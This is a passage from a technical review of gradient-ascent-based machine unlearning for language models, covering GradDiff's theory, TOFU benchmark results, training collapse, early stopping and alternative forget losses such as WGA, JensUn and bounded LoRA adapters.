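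With 20 forget examples, the theorem no longer applies. Retraining now lowers the weight, and descent-ascent also lowers it but continues past the retrained value. Stopping early could help here if someone knew when to stop. Each set's shares add up to one, so a forget set that is under-represented in some groups must be over-represented in others, and descent-ascent cannot start in the wrong direction in every group. The claim that doing nothing beats descent-ascent is therefore strongest for forget sets that resemble random samples. A forget set about one person or topic is more like the group with 20 forget examples, where descent-ascent risks overshooting the retrained value.

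The endless fall in that last row comes from the exponential loss, whose gradient keeps growing as the model gets an example more wrong. The logistic loss has a bounded gradient, so the ridge penalty eventually outweighs it. With the logistic loss and the same numbers, the objective would have a minimum, and the weight would settle near −10. The practical result would be hardly better, because a retained example in the group would have a probability of about 0.00005.

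Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also show that, as the ridge penalty shrinks, the distance between the descent-ascent and retrained solutions can grow without limit, even while the original and retrained solutions converge. They take this as a sign that descent-ascent is volatile. In their formulas, however, the descent-ascent weight is zero in this limit, and the distance grows because the retrained weight grows.

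One could hope to repair the damage by fine-tuning on the retain set afterwards. A further example in *Ascent Fails to Forget* shows that this can fail in a nonlinear model. A classifier with two parameters has to separate 14 points at four locations:

| Location | Points | Label |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | Negative |
| 1 | 4 | Positive |
| 3 | 1 | Negative |
| 4 | 4 | Positive |

The best boundary classifies 13 points correctly and misclassifies the single point at 3. If two of the four points at 4 are to be forgotten, retraining without them gives the same boundary and gets 11 of the remaining 12 right. In descent-ascent, the two forget points cancel the two retained points at 4, so that location no longer affects the boundary. The classifier moves to a boundary that gets the point at 3 right and the two retained points at 4 wrong. That boundary is a local minimum, and gradient descent on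 the retain set does not leave it. A different balance between ascent and descent would avoid the problem in this example, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues point out that one can construct a similar counterexample for any balance.

They tested the methods on ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Their descent-ascent takes ascent steps and then descent steps instead of adding the two gradients, although they show that the two procedures are nearly the same at small learning rates. They tried 35 settings of GA and 48 of descent-ascent on each of nine forget sets of 10, 100 or 500 images. Three of the sets were random, and the other six contained images with an unusually strong or distinctive influence on the model's predictions. For every setting, they trained 100 models and compared the distribution of their prediction margins with that of 100 retrained models.

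Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. On the most influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. On a random set of ten images, some GA runs did approach the retrained models without much damage, but only at particular learning rates and stopping points, and identifying those required comparison with the retrained models. On one of the other influence-based sets, some descent-ascent runs improved the forget score without breaking the model. These runs used about a quarter as much compute as full retraining, to remove 0.2% of the data.

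The retain term therefore helped in some cases, but not reliably. This fits the explanation based on dependence between the forget and retain sets, though influential images also differ from random ones in ways other than their overlap with the retain set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only simple models and that they do not know which correlations do the most harm.

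### How far GradDiff settles from the retrained model

Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, calculate the exact distance between the unlearned and retrained models for linear regression with a squared-error loss and a ridge penalty. They compare the models' outputs because two models can have the same loss and behave differently. In one of their experiments, four unlearning methods reached forget losses between 4.37 and 4.40, but their distances from the retrained model varied by a factor of 58.

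They write GradDiff with a weight ρ on the forget term instead of a weight λ on the retain term, and they divide both sums by the total number of training examples, n. A forget example therefore counts as much as a retain example when ρ = 1, and the method is retraining when ρ = 0. TOFU averages over each set separately, so λ = 1 gives each forget example 9 times the weight of a retain example on the 10% split and 99 times on the 1% split. TOFU therefore runs GradDiff at the equivalent of ρ = 9 or ρ = 99.

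For a single forget example, let e be the retrained model's error on it, and let K be the example's "self-leverage", which measures how little the retained data constrain the model's output on it. GradDiff's output on that example then differs from the retrained model's by

s/(1 − s) × e, where s = ρK/n

At s = 0.1 the difference is about a tenth of the retrained model's error, at 0.5 it equals that error, and at 0.9 it is nine times as large. When s exceeds 1, the objective curves downwards in some direction and has no minimum. For a larger forget set, K becomes a matrix, and its largest eigenvalue replaces K in the stability condition.

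In the linear case, the retain term, with the help of the ridge penalty, stops the ascent exactly when s is below 1. The formula also shows that minimizing the GradDiff objective does not generally produce the retrained model. The two models agree on the forget example only if ρ is zero or the retrained model already predicts that example perfectly. Otherwise, GradDiff's error on that example is larger than the retrained model's.

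The effect on retained examples depends on a second quantity, the "cross-leverage", which measures how strongly changes aimed at the forget set affect retain outputs. In the two-example model with separate weights, a squared-error loss would give a cross-leverage of zero. The self-leverage, which determines whether the objective has a minimum, would be very high because only the ridge penalty would hold the forget weight in place. The ascent is therefore hardest to stop when it does no harm to the retain set.

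The threshold does not carry over directly to language models, because the gradient of a squared error grows with the error, whereas the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits levels off. Zhao and colleagues extend the formula to neural networks by approximating the network near the retrained model. For GradDiff and two related methods on two image datasets, the predicted and actual changes in the outputs on the forget set had correlations of 0.89 to 0.98. However, they found the solutions for this test by starting from the retrained model and tracking the solution as they introduced a small amount of ascent. They also show that a run starting from the original model, as real unlearning must, can arrive at a different solution, for which the prediction fails.

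The formula can be used to choose a ρ that keeps s at a safe value such as 0.3. With ρ chosen this way, training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was stable on all 330 forget sets. GradDiff's logits differed from those of the retrained model by only about 0.01 for random forget sets and 0.04 when the model had to forget a whole digit. But the leverages were so large, averaging over a million for 4,000 training examples, that the rule gives a ρ of roughly 0.001. At that setting, GradDiff is almost the same as training on the retain set alone. A strong enough retain term can therefore keep the ascent stable, but it allows very little of it.

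In the linear formulas, GA with a ridge penalty, unlike the methods with a retain term, uses no information about the retained data, so its distance from the retrained model includes all of that model's output. In the experiments, GA's final predictions differed from the retrained model's by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) of 0.7 to 3, compared with at most 0.00001 for the methods with a retain term. Part of that gap arises because the experiments started those methods at the retrained model and gave them only a little ascent.

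Zhao and colleagues also computed approximate leverage scores for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU before unlearning. The scores had rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49 with how much unlearning later disturbed each retain example. These correlations are well above chance but no better than those for simpler scores based on an example's loss or gradient size, and the leverage scores did not predict the size of the disturbance.

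### The margin argument and its missing step

A different theoretical claim is that the retain term stops GradDiff too soon. Yin and colleagues measure unlearning by the answer margin, the log-probability of the correct token minus that of the most likely wrong token. If the correct token has a probability of 0.1 and the most likely wrong token 0.4, the margin is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4. They take the margin at the position in each answer where the model is least certain, because most other tokens are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on data about the author, and then average these margins over the forget set.

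For the retrained Llama-3.2-1B reference on TOFU's 10% split, this average is −4.01. Yin and colleagues compared 14 unlearning methods, including GradDiff, with retrained references at three model sizes. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the unlearned model's margin stayed above the reference's, so it still favoured the correct token more than a model that had never learned it. They call this the margin cliff. They also found that methods that left a higher margin tended to produce models that recovered more of the forgotten answers after brief retraining on 20 forget examples.

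Their Theorem 2 is meant to explain the pattern. Its proof has two parts, the first of which is always true. If the correct token has probability p, the wrong tokens share the remaining 1 − p, so the most likely of them has probability at most 1 − p. The margin is therefore at least log p − log(1 − p), the correct token's log-odds. For example, if p = 0.1, the margin is at least log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2.

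The other part is an assumption. It says that wherever training settles, the retain term keeps the average log-odds above some floor. If that floor is higher than the reference's margin, the unlearned model's margin must be higher too. In symbols, with the floor written as ℓ*,

unlearned margin − reference margin ≥ ℓ* − reference margin

The floor is the only part of the theorem that concerns training. A floor of −100 would satisfy the assumption but prove nothing of interest, because the reference's margin is about −4.

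Yin and colleagues give a plausible reason to expect a useful floor for losses such as NPO. The forget gradient fades, so even a modest pull from the retain term can eventually balance it. They expect the pull to be stronger when the forget and retain sets share more text. On TOFU's 10% split, about 44% of the distinct word pairs in the forget questions and answers also occur in the retain set. They say the floor disappears when there is no overlap, as in the two-example model with separate weights.

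Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning does not work for GradDiff. GradDiff's forget gradient does not fade, so the retain gradient could balance it at an arbitrarily low forget probability. A floor on that probability would require the retain gradient to dominate below some level, which they call "a retain-coercivity property we do not derive". They assume the floor instead.

The two-example model shows why the assumption matters. With the shared weight, training can settle at log-odds of −4.3 when λ = 2.2, −5.9 when λ = 2.1, and −10.6 when λ = 2.01. As λ approaches 2, the resting point falls without limit. When λ = 1 there is no resting point, so a theorem about resting points does not apply to the run.

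Elsewhere in the same work, Yin and colleagues write that GA lacks the retain term that "pins GradDiff at a cliff-side stationary point". This states as fact something they admit they only assumed. The retain term may pin GradDiff there in some runs, but neither the theorem nor the form of the objective implies that it does.

Their measurements do not establish it either. They computed the average log-odds of each finished model and found it above the reference's margin in 34 of the 42 combinations, including GradDiff at two of the three model sizes. In those cases, the part of the proof that always holds is enough to show, without the assumption, that the margin is above the reference's, but only for the model at the end of training. Yin and colleagues present it as an advantage that the check does not require training to have converged, but this also means the check cannot show that training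 converged. A GradDiff run that was still moving downwards when its scheduled epochs ended would also pass.

Only GradDiff on the 8-billion-parameter model ended below the reference, and that model's general abilities were badly damaged. Yin and colleagues treat this as a degenerate case in which the retain term failed to hold the level. But they assumed the floor without deriving it, so the result is better read as a counterexample to the idea that the retain term reliably provides one. The probabilities of individual tokens also fell much further than the averages suggest. Across all the models, the least likely correct tokens had probabilities between 10⁻³² and 10⁻⁵, so any floor applies to the average and not to each token.

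They also argue that longer training would not lower the margin, because a model at a stationary point stays there. But whether GradDiff reaches a stationary point is the question in dispute, so the argument assumes its answer. A direct test would continue a GradDiff run well past its usual length and track the margin, the size of the combined gradient and the growth of the weights. If the retain term does stop the ascent, the combined gradient should shrink towards zero and the margin should stop moving while the forget term's gradient is still nearly at full strength.

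## What happens during training runs

Researchers have to evaluate a model repeatedly while it unlearns to see whether the retain term restrains the ascent in practice, as Zhang and colleagues did for GA and GradDiff in 2024. They found that a model can lose its general abilities within a few updates, and named this catastrophic collapse. Jang and colleagues had already seen GA damage models trained to forget many passages at once, but Zhang and colleagues tracked the damage as it developed.

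### A small synthetic run

Zhang and colleagues' theorem on how fast GA moves away from its starting point has no retain set, but their first experiment includes one. It uses 200 forget points and 1,000 retain points, each with 16 coordinates and a label of 0 or 1 that the model has to predict. In the main version, the forget points cluster around 1 in every coordinate and the retain points around −1. Forget labels are mostly 1 and retain labels mostly 0. The model passes each point through 128 fixed random features and trains only the weights that combine them.

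The researchers trained one model on all 1,200 points and a reference model on only the retain points. They then ran each unlearning method for 2,000 steps and measured how far the model's predictions were from the reference's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They call this the forget distance on the forget set and the retain distance on the retain set. Before unlearning, the forget distance was 1.70 and the retain distance was 0.02.

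GA and GradDiff (with λ = 1) both brought the forget distance below 0.005 within 1,200 steps, so at some point they almost matched the reference on the forget set. But the retain distance diverged for both methods as training continued. With NPO plus a retain term, the retain distance rose slowly and then levelled off.

The retain loss covered the same points on which the researchers measured the damage, so an unrepresentative retain sample cannot explain GradDiff's failure here. The retain term was too weak to preserve the predictions on those points, as in the two-example model with a shared weight and λ = 1.

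A high learning rate does not explain it either. Zhang and colleagues searched for a learning rate for each method that would keep it stable for 2,000 steps, and chose 0.0005 for GA and GradDiff, a tenth of the rate for NPO.

### The TOFU runs

For the language-model experiments, Zhang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat with the AdamW optimiser, a batch size of 32 and five random seeds. The learning rate rose to 10⁻⁵ during the first epoch and then declined linearly. They trained for ten epochs, twice as long as Maini and colleagues had. Ten epochs is roughly 12 updates on the 1% split, 60 on the 5% and 125 on the 10%.

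When the model was evaluated after every update on the 1% split, GA and GradDiff both reached their highest forget quality at the sixth update, and their performance then fell sharply. The original five-epoch TOFU schedule is about six updates long on this split. Doubling the number of epochs can therefore take GA from near its best score to a very poor one, although the two learning-rate schedules were not identical.

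On the larger splits, the researchers evaluated the model once per epoch. Forget quality again rose and fell, but neither method reached 0.05, the conventional threshold for a pass. In a GA run on the 5% split, model utility dropped quickly to zero, and the model's predictions on general-knowledge questions moved far from the original model's.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, ran the same two baselines with the same peak learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. For each method, they reported the epoch with the highest forget quality:

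| TOFU split | Method | Forget quality | Model utility (0.62 before unlearning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | GA | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1% | GradDiff | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 5% | GA | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 5% | GradDiff | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 10% | GA | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |
| 10% | GradDiff | 0.009 | 0.17 |

Neither method passes on the 10% split in either set of runs, but on the 5% split GradDiff passes in Ji and colleagues' run and fails in Zhang and colleagues'. Random variation may explain the difference, since Ji and colleagues attribute their failure to reproduce NPO's published scores on the 1% split to sensitivity to random seeds. A short-lived peak could also be measured in one run and missed in another if it fell between evaluations. The 5% result is best treated as borderline. Even where GradDiff passed, the model had lost almost half of its utility.

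### Why forget quality falls again

Forget quality compares the unlearned model with a retrained reference, which still writes fluent English and assigns reasonable probabilities to plausible answers. This is why forget quality falls when GA continues to make the forgotten answers less likely.

TOFU's test compares the truth ratios of the model being unlearned with those of the reference model. A truth ratio is low when a model gives true answers a higher probability than false ones. Before unlearning, the model favours true answers more strongly than the reference does, so its ratios are lower. Gradient ascent weakens that preference and moves the two distributions closer together. But the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is sensitive to a gap in either direction, so forget quality falls again once the model's ratios move past the reference's or become erratic.

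A broken model's ratios can become erratic, as a made-up example shows. TOFU adjusts each answer's probability for its length, so the ratio depends on the average log-probability per token. If the reference model gives a true answer an average of −1.0 and a false one −1.1, the ratio is about 0.9. A broken model might give the true answer −30 and the false one −33, for a ratio of 0.05, then −33 and −30 on the next question, for a ratio of 20. The two log-probabilities still differ by only about a tenth, but they are now so large in magnitude that the ratios vary widely.

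A model left with no utility after gradient ascent (GA) can still have a higher forget quality than the original model. In Ji and colleagues' run on the 10% split, GA's best epoch had a utility of zero, but its forget quality was 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, billions of times higher than the original model's 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Both values are far too low to pass the test.

### What the output looks like

Ji and colleagues give an example of a model that has to forget a document about Isaac Newton. They use KL minimisation rather than plain GA or GradDiff. This method combines the same forget term with a penalty for drifting from the original model. They asked the model where and when three people were born. Newton was in the forget set, Aristotle was in the retain set, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was in neither.

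| Epoch | Newton (forget) | Aristotle (retain) | Hinton (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Claims not to know | Correct | Claims not to know |
| 10 | "Sorry", then "Christmas" over and over | Correct year, then "Christmas" over and over | An apology, then "Christmas" over and over |

At epoch 5, the model appears to have unlearned successfully if one asks only about Newton and Aristotle. Its answer about Hinton shows the damage, because nothing in the retain set protected that answer. By epoch 10, the retain set no longer protects the answer about Aristotle either.

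The repeated word comes from the forgotten text, since the original model answered that Newton was born on Christmas Day. Ascent lowers the probability of "Christmas" at its place in that answer, but it does not directly prevent the model from producing the word elsewhere. Ordinary words also show an early sign of damage. The original model wrote "born on" in its answers about both Newton and Hinton, but at epoch 1 the word "on" is missing from both. This would fit with GA suppressing every token of a forget answer, including the grammatical ones, and with that change carrying over to other prompts. However, three questions to one model are only an illustration.

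Ji and colleagues also tracked the loss for this method on TOFU's 10% split. The forget loss rose rapidly instead of levelling off, and utility ended near zero.

Another experiment used GA and GradDiff for five epochs to make Mistral-7B forget passages from the Harry Potter books. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on unrelated Wikipedia text rose from 9.8 to 48.1 with GA and to 15.8 with GradDiff. GradDiff's retain term considerably reduced this damage but did not prevent it.

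### A much faster collapse

Yin and colleagues published a gradient ascent run in 2026 in which the loss on the retain set reached the hundreds within roughly ten steps. If this is an average per token, the model was giving almost all of its probability to wrong tokens, which is far worse than guessing at random. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.8.

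This run differs from a standard GA baseline in both its starting model and its training steps. It started from a Llama-3.2-1B model that had already been through unlearning on TOFU's 10% split with CRNPO, a variant of NPO. Yin and colleagues then took each step on a single example at a fixed learning rate, whereas the earlier TOFU runs averaged over 32 examples and varied the learning rate. Ten such steps use at most ten of the 400 forget examples, and one unusual example can change the weights a lot.

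The starting point may matter less than it seems. The CRNPO model averaged 0.89 on four forgetting measures, where lower is better. This was the worst score among the 14 methods Yin and colleagues compared, so it still knew most of the forget set. The step settings probably had more influence on how quickly the model collapsed.

Yin and colleagues describe the run as an illustration, and it shows that unchecked ascent can destroy a small model almost immediately. But it is a poor basis for estimating how many steps GA can safely take in a normal TOFU run, where both baselines were still improving at the fifth update on the 1% split.

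### Whether early stopping rescues gradient ascent

A defender of GA could reply that these runs went on too long. The synthetic experiment gives this reply some support, because GA almost matched the retrained model on the forget set before the retain distance diverged. Researchers who use GA usually stop after a few epochs.

Zhang and colleagues say that the right stopping time varies greatly from case to case and follows no clear pattern. They base this on a few training curves, not a systematic comparison of stopping rules. The curves are a good reason not to use the same number of steps for every task, but a stopping rule that adapts to the model might still work.

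A stronger answer is that their plot of forget quality against utility shows each method at the epoch where its forget quality was highest. Ji and colleagues chose their reported epochs the same way. GA and GradDiff therefore already had the benefit of early stopping, to the nearest epoch, and still failed on the 10% split. Choosing epochs this way also requires the retrained reference model, which a developer who needs unlearning would not normally have.

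In the synthetic experiment, Zhang and colleagues plotted forget distance against retain distance over the whole run, so the comparison does not depend on one stopping point. NPO still had a better trade-off than GA, and NPO with a retain term did better than all the other methods.

Some stopping rules do not need a retrained model. Jang and colleagues stopped training once the model reproduced a passage less well than an average unseen one. *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar idea for pretraining text, where retraining is far too expensive. The researchers measured the original model's perplexity on new documents of the same kind as the forget set. This value can serve as a target because a retrained model should have about the same perplexity on the forget set.

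They tested GA on Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and also combined it with descent on retained text of the same kind, which is a form of GradDiff. The perplexities on the forget set were as follows:

| Forget set | Before | Target | After GA | After GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 arXiv papers | 3.65 | 3.69 | 3.70 | 3.69 |
| 2,000 GitHub files | 2.40 | 3.42 | 3.53 | 3.45 |
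| 100 books | 7.62 | 10.11 | 9.64 | 10.27 |

GA came close to the target in all three cases, and the model did not collapse. Its average score on four general benchmarks was 45.5 before unlearning and between 44.9 and 45.5 after. This is the clearest evidence here that a limited amount of GA can leave a large model usable. The arXiv case adds little because the original model's perplexity was already almost at the target.

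A model unlearned with GA can match the retrained model's average perplexity and still differ from it in other ways. On the GitHub files, GA pushed perplexity slightly past the target, but the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly fell only from 80.7% to 78.2%, against a target of 72.9%. This may be because GA's push is weakest on confident predictions, so it can greatly raise the average loss while leaving most correct predictions in place. An attack that tries to tell training text from unseen text also still worked fairly well on these files. Its score fell from 82 to 74, where 50 is chance.

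Adding the retain term did not always help. On the GitHub files, GradDiff cut the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 16.5 to 2.4, whereas GA alone left it at 14.6. The researchers still found that GradDiff was less sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters, which can make a good setting easier to find.

These results are compatible with the TOFU failures because the tasks differ. TOFU requires a close match to the retrained model on facts that the model has just memorised in fine-tuning, whereas in the Yi-6B experiments the target is an average perplexity on ordinary pretraining text. Early stopping can prevent collapse in both settings, but on TOFU's 10% split the model loses much of its utility before it matches the retrained model closely enough.

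### Whether smaller steps help

Lowering the learning rate slows the collapse but does not by itself change where GA is heading. With plain gradient descent and small steps, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves the model in almost the same place. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected the learning rate in the synthetic experiment to affect how many steps each method needs, but not its trade-off between the two distances.

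A lower learning rate can still make early stopping easier. On the 1% split, GA reached its best point after only six updates, and smaller updates would provide more checkpoints to choose from. Because of AdamW and random batches, a different learning rate might also lead to a somewhat better model. Zhang and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for every method on TOFU, so those results do not show how well GA performs when tuned separately.

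In 2025, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tuned gradient ascent separately, using a small image classifier. Tuning helped on some forget sets but not others, and finding good settings required retrained models for comparison.

Another option is to shrink the forget step but not the retain step. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, multiply the ascent gradient by a weight c between 0 and 1. At each update, their method also shrinks the existing weights slightly and adds random noise. Without the shrinking and the noise, the change to the weights would be

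−η × (retain gradient − c × forget gradient)

where η is the learning rate and both gradients are those of the ordinary loss. This is GradDiff with λ = 1/c and a learning rate of cη. Setting c to 0.1, for example, is the same as setting λ to 10.

A smaller forget step of this kind changes where training ends up because it changes the balance between the forget and retain terms. It is a way to tune GradDiff but cannot fix GA, which has no retain gradient. Good results from Tran and Woo's full method would not show that a small c is enough, since the noise and the shrinking also affect the outcome. The adjustment is also of limited use, because in Zhao and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the forget weight that kept GradDiff stable allowed almost no ascent.

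## Experiments that change the forget loss

Replacing the forget term and leaving the rest of the training unchanged can test whether that term causes the collapse. If the model then keeps its utility, the original forget term was probably the cause. The comparison is informative only if the baseline collapses under the same settings and the new loss still makes the model forget, since a method that changes nothing also preserves utility. Most of these experiments also train on retain data, which protects utility by itself and makes the effect of the forget term harder to isolate.

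### Making the push fade

Wang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test. Their weighted gradient ascent (WGA) multiplies each token's GA term by a power of that token's probability, p:

WGA objective = mean over the forget set of the sum over tokens of p^α × log p

The formula only makes sense if training treats p^α as a fixed weight, without differentiating it. Otherwise the objective would be lowest at p = e^(−1/α), which is about 0.82 for α = 5, and training would settle there with the answer almost intact. With a fixed weight, the gradient with respect to the correct token's logit is p^α × (1 − p), and setting α to 0 gives GA.

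| Probability of the correct token | GA | WGA, α = 1 | WGA, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.000009 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁵ |

At α = 5, WGA barely pushes a token's probability down once it has fallen to 10%. It therefore works mainly on tokens that the model still predicts confidently, which are the ones GA pushes least.

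For the TOFU comparison, the researchers gave both losses the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and five epochs. Both runs also included a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set, so the "GA" in their results is really TOFU's KL minimisation. Besides TOFU's own scores, they report extraction strength, which is high when the model needs little extra information to reproduce an original answer in full. Before unlearning, Llama-2-7B had a utility of 0.63 and an extraction strength of about 0.8 on both sets. Afterwards, the scores were:

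| TOFU split | Forget loss | Model utility | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retain set | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | GA | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 1% | WGA | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 5% | GA | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5% | WGA | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10% | GA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10% | WGA | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

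On the two larger splits, GA destroyed the model despite the retain penalty, while WGA kept nearly all of the model's utility and still made the forgotten answers hard to extract. Phi-1.5 showed the same pattern, with a utility of 0 for GA and at least 0.51 for WGA. Utility alone was not enough to judge the methods. Another method, which trains the model to give a new answer to each forget question, kept a utility of 0.65 on the 5% split, but extraction strength on the forget set rose from 0.77 to 0.84.

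But WGA also changes the balance between the forget and retain terms. At α = 5, its push never exceeds 0.067, whereas GA's approaches 1, and the retain penalty keeps the same weight. Some of the benefit could therefore come from a relatively stronger retain term. Running GA with its forget term multiplied by a small constant would test this.

The gradient-effect analysis partly fills this gap because Wang and colleagues applied it to each forget loss without a retain term. The G-effect estimates how much an update harms the model on a given set. With GA, the harm to the retain set followed the same course as the harm to the forget set and eventually exceeded it. With WGA, the harm to the retain set was much smaller than the effect on the forget set, even at α = 0.1, where a token with a probability of one in a million still receives a quarter of the full push. The fading itself therefore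 seems to help, even when it is slow.

In roughly the first 20 of about 60 steps, GA could affect the forget set more than it harmed the retain set. Wang and colleagues therefore describe WGA as a form of early stopping in which each token stops at its own time, instead of the whole run ending early. Applying NPO's weight to each token separately, instead of to the whole answer, also raised Llama-2-7B's utility on the 10% split from 0.51 to 0.64. That comparison is less controlled because the two versions used different values of β.

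In these runs, the researchers clipped gradients to a maximum length of 1, and GA still reduced utility to zero. This suggests that collapse may not require exploding gradients, and that a steady push that never fades may be enough. Large gradients could still play a role, though, because clipping shrinks the forget and retain terms together, so a very large forget gradient can still outweigh the retain penalty.

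Wang and colleagues found that the losses they analysed still did some harm to the retain set, and they conclude that a retain term remains necessary. WGA also did not bring Llama-2-7B close to the retrained reference on the larger splits, where its forget quality was lower than that of the collapsed GA models. On Phi-1.5, it did pass the 5% split, with a forget quality of 0.27. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove as much of the targeted knowledge as possible, which is a different goal from matching a retrained model.

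### A bounded loss with a target

JensUn, the method of Singh and colleagues, replaces the forget term with one that is bounded below and has a specific target. If P is the model's distribution over the next token, Q is a target that favours a refusal, and M is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

½ × KL(P‖M) + ½ × KL(Q‖M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result always lies between 0 and log 2, or about 0.69. Singh and colleagues use the same divergence in their retain term, so comparing JensUn with GradDiff tests a change to both terms.

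The push on the forgotten token follows from the gradient that Yin and colleagues give for this loss. If the target puts all its probability on one refusal token, and the model gives that token probability r and the forgotten token probability p, the push is

½ × p × r × log(1 + 1/r)

Suppose the forgotten token starts with a probability of 0.99 and the refusal token with one in a million. JensUn's push is then about 0.000007, compared with 0.01 for GA. When the two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, JensUn's push is 0.13 and GA's is 0.5. JensUn's push therefore starts small, peaks partway through, and shrinks again as the forgotten token's probability approaches zero.

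When Yin and colleagues compared methods on TOFU's 10% split with Llama-3.2-1B, JensUn kept more utility than GradDiff or NPO but also forgot much less:

| Method | Model utility | Average of four forgetting measures (lower is better) | Extraction strength, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| GradDiff | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| NPO | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

This is weak evidence that a bounded forget loss prevents collapse, since the model retained most of the forget set. The slow start may be one reason it retained so much, although AdamW partly compensates for small gradients. JensUn might also remove more with other settings or a longer run. A fair test would compare the methods' utility at the same level of forgetting.

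### Keeping the loss and limiting the weights

In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) kept GradDiff's cross-entropy forget term and limited how the weights could change. They argue that ascent makes weights and gradients grow without limit. This is compatible with the bound of √2 on GradDiff's forget gradient, because that bound is on the gradient with respect to the logits, while their argument concerns the weights.

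The first step in the argument is that the loss can grow without limit only if the logits do, because the loss is at most the logarithm of the vocabulary size plus twice the largest absolute value of any logit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, a loss of 100 requires at least one logit with an absolute value of about 45 or more.

A network's last layer computes the logits by multiplying a weight matrix W by the activations a from the layer before. The gradient with respect to W therefore has a length of

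(length of the logit gradient) × (length of a)

During ascent, the length of the logit gradient stays at or below √2 but does not approach zero. This leaves two possibilities:

- If the activations stay bounded, so does the gradient with respect to W. The logits can then become arbitrarily large only if W does.
- If the activations grow without limit, the gradient with respect to W does too, at least at some steps.

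The theorem proves that the weights or their gradients diverge, but not necessarily both. When the activations stay bounded, the gradients do too, but the weights still grow indefinitely because the steps never become small enough to stop them. Yin and colleagues' bound for GradDiff also allows the weight gradients to explode, since the logits' derivatives with respect to the weights can grow.

The theorem covers pure ascent in a simple feedforward network, so it does not prove that GradDiff diverges. It may not apply exactly to the language-model runs either. Those runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added matrix, AB^T. Models such as Phi-1.5 also normalise the activations that enter the output layer. If both that normalisation and the output layer stay frozen, the logits are bounded, so the loss cannot go to infinity, although weights in earlier layers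 can still become very large.

Garg and colleagues used GradDiff to train Phi-1.5 on TOFU's 10% split for 1,000 iterations, many more than a standard TOFU run. With ordinary LoRA, the gradient with respect to the weights reached about 100,000. They then applied a bounded function, either the hyperbolic tangent or a sine, to every entry of the LoRA product AB^T in the feedforward layers. With the sine, the gradient stayed between about 10 and 100.

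| Method on Phi-1.5, 10% split | Forget quality | Model utility | Word overlap with forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Retrained reference | 1 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| GradDiff, all weights | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| GradDiff, ordinary LoRA | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| GradDiff, tanh | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| GradDiff, sine | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

If these results hold up, a forget term that never fades does not have to cause collapse, because the damage also depends on how freely the weights can move. However, all four GradDiff runs used retain data, so they do not show that a bounded adapter would prevent collapse with GA alone. Garg and colleagues also copied most of the baseline scores from other papers, so training details may differ between rows.

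It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the bound. The hyperbolic tangent limits each entry to between −1 and 1, but individual weights in a language model are typically a few hundredths, so this limit still allows a very large change. For small values, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so the tanh adapter should behave like an ordinary one until its entries become unusually large. The sine version does more than bound the entries. It multiplies each entry by a frequency before taking the sine, which also raises the rank of the added matrix. Garg and colleagues report that bounded functions did better than the unbounded function ReLU, which supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

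Changing the loss can also work. The ME+GD baseline replaces ascent with a loss that makes the model's predictions on the forget set more uncertain. With an ordinary LoRA adapter, it reached a forget quality of 0.79 and a utility of 0.52, close to the sine version. Another baseline, the bounded inverted hinge loss, kept a utility of 0.51 when all weights were trained and reduced word overlap with the forgotten answers to 0.53. Its forget quality was only 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a bounded loss can protect utility without bringing the model close to the retrained reference.

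### Two alternatives tested where gradient ascent did not collapse

Smoothed gradient ascent, from Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, pairs each forget example with K − 1 "normal" examples. On TOFU, these are the most similar examples in the retain set, or a safe response such as "I don't know" if nothing is similar enough. A smoothing rate r determines the weights:

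- the forget example gets −(1 − r(K − 1)/K);
- each normal example gets −r/K.

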